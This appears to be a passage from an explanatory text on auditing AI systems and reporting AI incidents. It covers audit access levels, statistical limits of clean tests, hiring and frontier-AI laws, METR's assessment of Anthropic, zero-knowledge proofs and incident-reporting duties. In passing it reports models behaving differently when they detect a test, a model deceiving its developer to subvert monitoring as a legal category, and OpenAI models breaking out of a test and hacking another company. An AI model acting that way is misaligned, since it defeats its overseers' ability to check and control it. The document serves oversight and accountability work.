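A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight in the model changes the hash, so an auditor can use it to check whether they have the right file.

He feeds the stored inputs to version 14 and gets 0.23, as expected. Then he compares those inputs with her form. Suppose she wrote on the form that she had worked for the same employer for six years, but the bank's software counted only the year since her last promotion. If each year in the job lowers the risk by one percentage point, the correct entry would have given her a score of 0.18, and she would have got the loan. Recomputing the score would not have revealed this mistake, because the stored input was already wrong.

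The bank could also rewrite its log before the auditor arrives. A common protection is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If the bank then alters an entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. The bank could hide the mismatch by recomputing every later hash, but the auditor could detect this if the bank had already sent the latest hash to the regulator.

How long to keep these records is harder to decide, because longer storage helps auditors but puts more personal data at risk. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the bank may learn only years later whether a borrower repays.

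A simple measure of a system's records is the share of sampled decisions that an auditor can fully reconstruct. Reconstructing 46 out of 50 gives a score of 92%. The auditor should also examine the four failures, which may all come from one week when logging was off.

### An internal audit before launch

The bank's own staff can check most of these records before the model refuses anyone. The best-known procedure comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues, many of them at Google, who published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* in 2020. For the loan model it would go roughly like this:

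1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the model is for and whom it could harm, such as self-employed applicants.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part and who is responsible for it, and interview those people.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that should exist, including descriptions of the data and the model. A missing document is a finding in itself.
4. **Testing.** They test for the harms they identified earlier and rank the failures by how likely and how severe they are.
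5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree on repairs and help decide whether to launch.

The order is sensible because the auditors commit to a list of possible harms before they see any test results. If they began with the tests, they would be tempted to focus on whatever was easy to measure. Raji and colleagues argue well for the procedure, but they illustrated it with hypothetical projects, so its success rate has not been measured.

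Internal auditors usually have the best access, and they can act before anyone is harmed. But they work for the company whose launch they might delay. Raji and colleagues intended their internal audit process to complement outside audits, not replace them.

### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

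| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word |
| White-box | Examine the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, data, documents and results of internal tests, and learn how the company uses the system |

An auditor needs only black-box access to run the earlier test of changing only an applicant's group, and a single changed score proves that the loan model uses group membership. If no score changes, the result is harder to interpret. If the model had only ten yes-or-no inputs, the auditor could try all 1,024 possible applicants, but nobody can try every prompt for a language model. Casper and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent.

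Black-box audits also test the system only as a whole. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give dangerous instructions. The model itself may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may be deleting its answers, and an auditor who sees only the final output can't tell which. If the filter is responsible, someone who steals the model without it could get the instructions.

White-box access makes several stronger tests possible. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which for image models works much better than guessing. They can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. Developers often train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but very little retraining can bring it back, which shows that the model never lost it.

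Examining a model's internals can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. The auditor could train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot probably can't adapt its answers to them. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the classifiers tried, and methods for reading a model's internals still miss a great deal.

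Some questions concern the company rather than the model, such as whether the bank discovered a problem in March and launched anyway in April. An auditor can't answer these from the weights. Data can also be quicker to check than behaviour. In the earlier example of a loan model that learned from debt-collection calls, anyone who read the list of input fields could have spotted the leak in minutes. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse-related content others had overlooked.

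*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. A document may instead describe the system that the company meant to build. This argument is compatible with the warning that auditors should not stop at black-box access, since it treats such access only as a minimum.

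Companies object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards:

- The company runs the auditor's white-box tests on its own servers, so that he gets the results but can't copy the weights.
- The auditor works in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.
- Contracts and law punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

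They add that the company's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. Finding no problems after a week of queries is weaker evidence than finding none after three months with the weights and the training data.

### How much a clean result proves

Even when a test is well designed, a perfect score leaves room for failures. Suppose an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen refusal letters and finds that every one states the model's real reasons. If a share *p* of all letters is wrong, the probability of finding none in *n* independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

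(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. A bank that sends 40,000 refusals a year might be giving false reasons to 400 people. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests:

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The formula requires the tests to be independent. If the auditor took 10 applications and had the language model draft 30 letters for each, the mistakes would probably cluster by application. In the worst case, the 300 letters would count as only 10 tests, and the limit would rise to 26%. The tests must also resemble real use, so the limit doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for inputs that fail. If a model detects signs of a test, it may behave differently than it would in real use, which weakens the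 results further.

### Who does the auditing

In aviation, an outside auditor with set qualifications checks an aircraft's systems against a common standard. Davis, Martin and Moon looked for the same conditions in AI in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026). They screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 on how an AI system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings.

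Few of these audits resembled those in aviation. Nearly 75% were internal. Almost two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The people who built a system often helped audit it, because they were the ones with access to the data and the model.

Davis and colleagues also counted which qualities the audits assessed:

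| Quality | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | 69.0% |
| Transparency | 56.9% |
| Accountability | 48.3% |
| Explainability | 19.0% |
| Auditability | 12.1% |

The last figure amounts to seven documents. It covers one type of audit, and the researchers searched the databases in November 2024, so it is limited evidence about AI audits in general or about current practice. Some auditors may also have considered auditability too obvious to list, since they had managed to do an audit. Still, a company that learns only that its model is accurate won't know whether next year's auditor can reconstruct this year's decisions.

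### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to require independence by law. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools needs a bias audit by an independent auditor every year and must publish a summary. The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

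If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The 373 employers without a posted audit report did not necessarily break the law, which applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law or withholds an audit because it dislikes the results.

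For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who work with the law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that sell the tools, and there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the responsible city agency in 2025. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

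Relying on complaints works poorly here because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software screened her. A more basic weakness is that nobody has a list of the employers the law covers, so even an agency with every completed audit report on file could not tell which employers had failed to produce one.

### Laws for frontier developers

Illinois avoids part of this problem by using a threshold that outsiders can often check. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, if they earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It is the first US state law to require such audits. California and New York regulate the same kind of company without requiring annual audits (Levi, Ridgway and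 colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. However, the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so the public won't necessarily see the evidence.

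California has instead started by regulating the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws from September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

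Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a pledge does not determine how deep the audit goes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels to make the depth explicit. The lower two are the more practical for now:

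| | Level 1: limited assurance | Level 2: moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical duration | A few weeks | Months at least |
| What the auditor examines | One system | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices |
| Access to the models | Queries to several versions and settings | Grey-box access; ability to remove safeguards |
| Access to the company | Limited non-public information about the system and related decisions | Extensive internal documents, parts of the training data, past incidents, staff interviews |

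The upper levels move towards continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A scale like this would let a law or contract specify "level 2" instead of "an audit".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent test of outside access to a frontier developer was voluntary. METR, an outside evaluator, examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing. It worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

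METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. In its main analysis, benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. The audit was unusual because METR had extensive outside-the-box access but not even black-box access to those models. That is defensible for assessing how fast a company is progressing, but METR had to rely on scores that Anthropic had measured. The assessment therefore doesn't fit the proposed levels either. Its interviews and internal records resemble level 2, but it lacked the model queries that even a level 1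 audit would include.

METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), while Anthropic could turn down requests for information and redact anything non-public. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

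METR's access to the private version of an Anthropic report still gave it information that outsiders could not have found. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at the time was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

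The terms of the three arrangements differ a good deal:

| | New York City's hiring law | Illinois act | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Employer or seller of the tool | Developer | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays | Employer or seller | Presumably the developer | Nobody, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| What the public gets | Summary of selection rates | High-level summary | METR's own report, with redactions |

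Working unpaid removes one pressure on an evaluator, but METR still needs the company's permission to come back. So far, this has not stopped it from disagreeing publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Editing rights have also varied. For a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Outsiders can't know what a fully independent evaluator would have added. METR has also worked on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which a later section covers.

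One remedy for the redactions would be to give a second evaluator the same access. If two teams with no ties to each other reached similar conclusions from the secret evidence, readers would not have to trust either team as much.

### Proving a check without showing the model

Cryptography offers another way to deal with secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. He ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

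For a model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, this ties the bank to one exact model without revealing it.
2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. Steps that don't fit this form use a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. The bank proves that it knows secret weights *w*, matching the commitment, for which

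   C(x, w) = y

The auditor sees the circuit C, the applicant's data x and the score y, but never the weights. He checks the proof without repeating the calculation, because the proof encodes the calculation so that a few random checks would almost certainly reveal a false step.

An auditor could use this to confirm that the committed model gives the applicant 0.23. The circuit can also include a whole test, so the bank could prove that the model refuses 20% of group A and 30% of group B in a committed set of records without revealing the model or the borrowers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKAudit, a system that extends such proofs to training, so that a company can prove properties of its training data without publishing the data.

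Large language models have long been too big for proofs that a specific model produced a specific reply, but that is changing. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which produces such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that they are needed because a user currently can't tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model to save money. An outside evaluator has a similar problem, since the model it tested may not be the one customers get. Volkswagen did something comparable when it sold diesel cars whose software behaved differently during emissions tests.

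*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs is more demanding, requiring about 72 times as much computation as running the model normally.

Proving every reply is therefore impractical for most uses, but an auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching it, by the same calculation as before. One proof per 1,000 requests adds only about 7% to the total computation. The provider must commit to every reply before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, since otherwise it could cheat on the rest.

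Such a proof shows only that a calculation was done correctly, and the calculation may still be a bad test. If the bank itself chose the records for the fairness test, it could leave out unfavorable ones and still produce a valid proof of a good result, so someone independent has to choose or certify the data. A proof about the committed model also doesn't cover applicants whom a loan officer rejected without using the model.

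The software can contain mistakes too. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's developers don't promise that their paper, formally checked protocol and running code all match. Formal checking also doesn't cover the program that produces the proofs. A fault there shouldn't cause a correct checking program to accept a false proof, but it might leak part of the secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs would have helped only a little with the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic could have proved that the figure of 1.9 followed from a committed list of benchmark scores without publishing the scores. But a proof could not have shown whether METR weighed its evidence sensibly. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it also based its conclusion partly on interviews with researchers.

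## Reporting negative impact: what must be reported, when and to whom

A faulty update can cause the bank's model to refuse thousands of people between audits. Unless the bank's own staff notice and tell someone who can act, the harm may continue until the auditor returns. The staff's work begins before launch, because people notice a harm more easily if they have already thought of it.

### Predicting harm before launch

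An impact assessment is a written prediction of whom a system could harm and how. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies and lenders that score people's creditworthiness. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, deployers must complete the assessment before they start using the system, update it if relevant facts change, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The European Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027.

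The template follows the structure of Article 27, which has six parts. The bank might fill them in like this:

| Part of the assessment | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Process that uses the system | Decisions on personal loans |
| Period and frequency of use | Daily, about 200,000 applications a year |
| People likely to be affected | Applicants and their households |
| Specific risks of harm | Refusing self-employed people because their income is irregular |
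| Human oversight | Loan officers can override a score |
| Response if harm occurs | Who can switch the model off, and where applicants can complain |

A bank could easily write "some groups may be disadvantaged" in the fourth row and forget about it. The entry becomes useful when the bank attaches a number that somebody watches. Suppose 500 self-employed people apply each month and the bank normally refuses 20% of them. The monthly refusal rate then has a standard error of

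√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

Chance alone would rarely push the rate above 25%, so the bank could set an alarm there. An update that doubles the rate to 40% would set off the alarm within a month, but one that raises it to 22% would probably go undetected for a long time, even though ten more people a month would lose their loans.

Complaints reveal some of the problems that such numbers miss, such as a refusal letter that insults the applicant. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments for developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers who sign it must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report them.

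### Incidents, hazards and near misses

When the alarm goes off, the bank has to classify the event. The usual terms come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines an AI *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include *near misses*, where harm was close but didn't happen.

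| What happened at the bank | Term |
|---|---|
| An update discriminated against an ethnic group, and the refusals went out | Incident |
| An employee spotted the same fault an hour before the refusals were due to go out | Hazard, and a near miss |
| Anyone in the IT department could change the cut-off without approval, but nobody had | Hazard |

The AI Act requires reports only of *serious* incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. In its draft guidelines on reporting, the European Commission (2025) says that the Act doesn't define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one.

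The bank usually has to determine whether it has breached fundamental rights. EU discrimination law doesn't generally protect people for being self-employed, so a doubled refusal rate may be bad lending but not a serious incident. If most of the self-employed applicants belong to an ethnic minority, though, the same figures could be evidence of indirect discrimination, which the bank would have to report. The bank may not be able to tell, because it may have no data on ethnicity.

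The bank has this duty even if a loan officer confirmed each refusal, because indirect causation is enough. Standard Intelligence gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an incorrect AI analysis.

### Who must report, and how fast

The main reporting duties differ in what must be reported, when and to whom. The American entries in this table follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

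| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 for new models |
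| EU code of practice | The same, for companies that signed | 2 to 15 days by severity, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | The same | Voluntary; supports compliance with Article 55 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
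| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

All three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The bank's loan model falls under Article 73. "Widespread infringement" can include the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three EU countries at once. A bank that used a discriminatory model in three countries could therefore have two days to report instead of fifteen. If the bank had bought the model, it would first have to inform the provider, which has the main duty to report.

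The American laws cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far more than a loan model needs. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. The fines reach $1 million for a first violation and, in New York and Illinois, up to $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies of this size, so fear of publicity is probably a stronger incentive to report.

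Reporting duties are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had them for general-purpose AI in July 2025. That year, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents, although several of these companies published reports on how people misused their models.

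The EU can also ask for information without waiting for a company to report. The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and what they changed afterwards.

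### The gap before anyone gets hurt

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. It is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
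3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three items require actual harm. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights in March. Nobody has been injured, so the developer has nothing to report under the first item. If someone uses the copy in June for an attack that kills a person, the developer must report it, but by then the police are probably investigating.

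The fourth item doesn't require harm, but it has several conditions that a developer may be unable to judge at first. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that finding out whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, often requires the information that a report is supposed to produce. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked another company, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably didn't require a report. State Senator Scott Wiener calls this gap in SB 53 a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

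The EU's definition is broader, since serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights is enough, but the harm or breach must still have occurred. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the July incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. The threshold is also unclear in practice. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes a later incident that the AI Office knew about but OpenAI had not formally reported.

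Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are likely to change what governments know about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas like biology or hacking, and security failures. To avoid overwhelming agencies with trivial reports, they would require a short notice for a wide range of events and a full report only for the grave ones. This seems right, because the state laws require very little in a first report. A developer who knows that someone has stolen its weights needs only an afternoon to write down the date and what happened.

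### From the first report to the repair

In the three states, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The EU code requires much more, including a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in it, the corrective measures and a root-cause analysis. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines don't cover these reports because the guidelines deal only with high-risk systems under Article 73.

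A root-cause analysis asks why each fault was possible until it reaches something the organisation can change. For the doubled refusals, it might go like this:

1. **Why did refusals double?** The model received an income of zero for any month without a payslip.
2. **Why did it receive zeros?** A new data supplier left those months blank, and the bank's software turned blanks into zeros.
3. **Why did the tests miss this?** Nearly everyone in the test data had a salary.
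4. **Why did nobody object to the test data?** No one was responsible for checking that it included the groups named in the impact assessment.

If the bank stops after the second question, it will fix the blanks, but the same tests will miss the next fault that affects self-employed people. The answer to the fourth question leads to a repair that also covers faults nobody has thought of yet.

Under Article 73, however, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so the bank shouldn't repair the model until it has done so. It can switch the model off immediately, but it should keep an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs.

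The bank also has to repair the harm to people. It can use the stored applications to score everyone again with the correct incomes. If the fault caused 100 extra refusals in a month, those 100 people need a new decision and an explanation, and some will have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. None of the three state laws requires a developer to inform the people harmed by a critical safety incident, though other laws may.

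### Public databases and whistleblowers

If a company doesn't report an incident, outsiders may still learn of it from the press or an employee. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, lets anyone submit an incident, which editors check and link to published reports. The OECD's monitor uses software to search news articles worldwide and sort the events into incidents and hazards. Freshfields reports that the Commission wants the EU's own monitoring to match the OECD's framework where possible, which would make the counts easier to compare.

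These databases help people find out what has gone wrong with similar systems elsewhere. A bank could search them for lending cases before it writes its impact assessment. But they contain mostly incidents noticed by journalists, who are unlikely to write about one applicant who was refused at 0.23.

Employees can know much more, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on advertising and sees a dangerous test result is not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the definition. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower laws, which both acts leave in force. New York's act has no whistleblower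 section.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. California's special protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. It doesn't cover disclosures to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own incident reports, though Illinois does protect disclosures to its equivalent agency. Both states require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

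California makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act, protects a wider group that also includes contractors, former staff and job applicants.

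### What aviation does differently

People in aviation have long reported near misses as well as accidents. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, removes names and other identifying details, warns the industry about urgent dangers and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

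Parts of this would transfer well to AI. A developer could report near misses to a body that can't fine it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report in anonymised and aggregated form, so that nobody suffers for having looked for problems. Without such protection, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

But the analogy with aviation is weak in several ways. Two aircraft that come closer than the minimum distance have had a near miss by definition, whereas nobody has set a comparable threshold for a chatbot. If a filter blocks a million dangerous requests a day, reporting each one as a near miss would be absurd. The reporters' motives also differ. A pilot is on board and could lose her licence, so she gains from both safer flying and a waived penalty. A bank's engineers don't suffer from its wrongful refusals, and a developer may fear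 lawsuits and bad press more than a fine that a regulator could waive. Finally, anonymity works for pilots because there are so many of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model may be enough to identify the developer.

### Publish the reports or keep them confidential?

All three American states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public-records laws. The public will instead get annual summaries of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, a summary vague enough to protect the developer may contain almost no information.

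California's legislature justified the secrecy by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, a report on how a model escaped its restrictions might help others repeat the escape. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors and lawyers can't read their reports.

Arnold and Llerena accept these concerns but stress that most of the relevant experts work outside government, so an agency that keeps a report to itself loses their help. After the July incident, academics, employees of rival companies and online sceptics publicly asked many of the questions that investigators needed to answer. Some state laws also limit how far agencies can share companies' assessments of their internal AI use, although those assessments may be important to national security.

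Giving different parts of a report to different readers would resolve much of the dispute. Once the danger has passed, the agency could publish what happened, who was affected and what the company changed. It could share the technical steps of an attack only with other authorities and companies that need to defend themselves. Aviation already shares lessons from incidents without identifying the person who reported them. However, there are so few frontier AI developers that the public version would often have to name the company.

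### Measuring how well reporting works

The simplest measure is the time from detection to report. Suppose a company reports five incidents after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 days. The average is 9.6 days, the median is 2, and four of the five meet a 15-day deadline. The median doesn't reflect the one late report, which may well concern the most embarrassing incident, so it is useful to give the share reported on time as well. It is also useful to give the time from the start of the harm to its detection, because a company that discovers a fault after a year and reports it the next day does well on the first measure.

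A second measure is the share of reports that identify a root cause. A company can inflate this share by writing "human error" every time, so a reviewer should check whether each cause led to a specific change and whether the same fault came back.

Coverage, the share of all incidents that appear in any report or database, is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method works here. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 are in both. The first database therefore contains 20 of the second one's 80 incidents, or a quarter. If it contains a quarter of *all* incidents, its 100 imply a total of

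N = (100 × 80) / 20 = 400

The two databases together list 100 + 80 − 20 = 160 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 400, so they cover about 40% and miss about 240. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 260 to 520 for the total.

The method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This is false if both rely on the press. Suppose 2,000 incidents really happened and newspapers covered 400 of them. The first database picks up a quarter of the covered incidents (100) and the second picks up a fifth (80), independently of each other. The expected overlap is

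400 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 20

These numbers are the same as those above, so the estimate is again 400. It includes only the incidents the newspapers covered and leaves out the 1,600 they did not cover. Real coverage is therefore 160 out of 2,000, or 8%, instead of 40%.

Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If the databases describe five shared incidents so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to about 533. The databases must also count the same kind of event, since one that includes near misses will overlap less with one that doesn't. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as court records or complaints to a regulator.

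Coverage also affects how to read a trend. People often take a rising number of reports as evidence that AI is causing more harm, but better reporting has the same effect:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 400 | 300 |
| Share reported | 10% | 30% |
| Reports | 40 | 90 |

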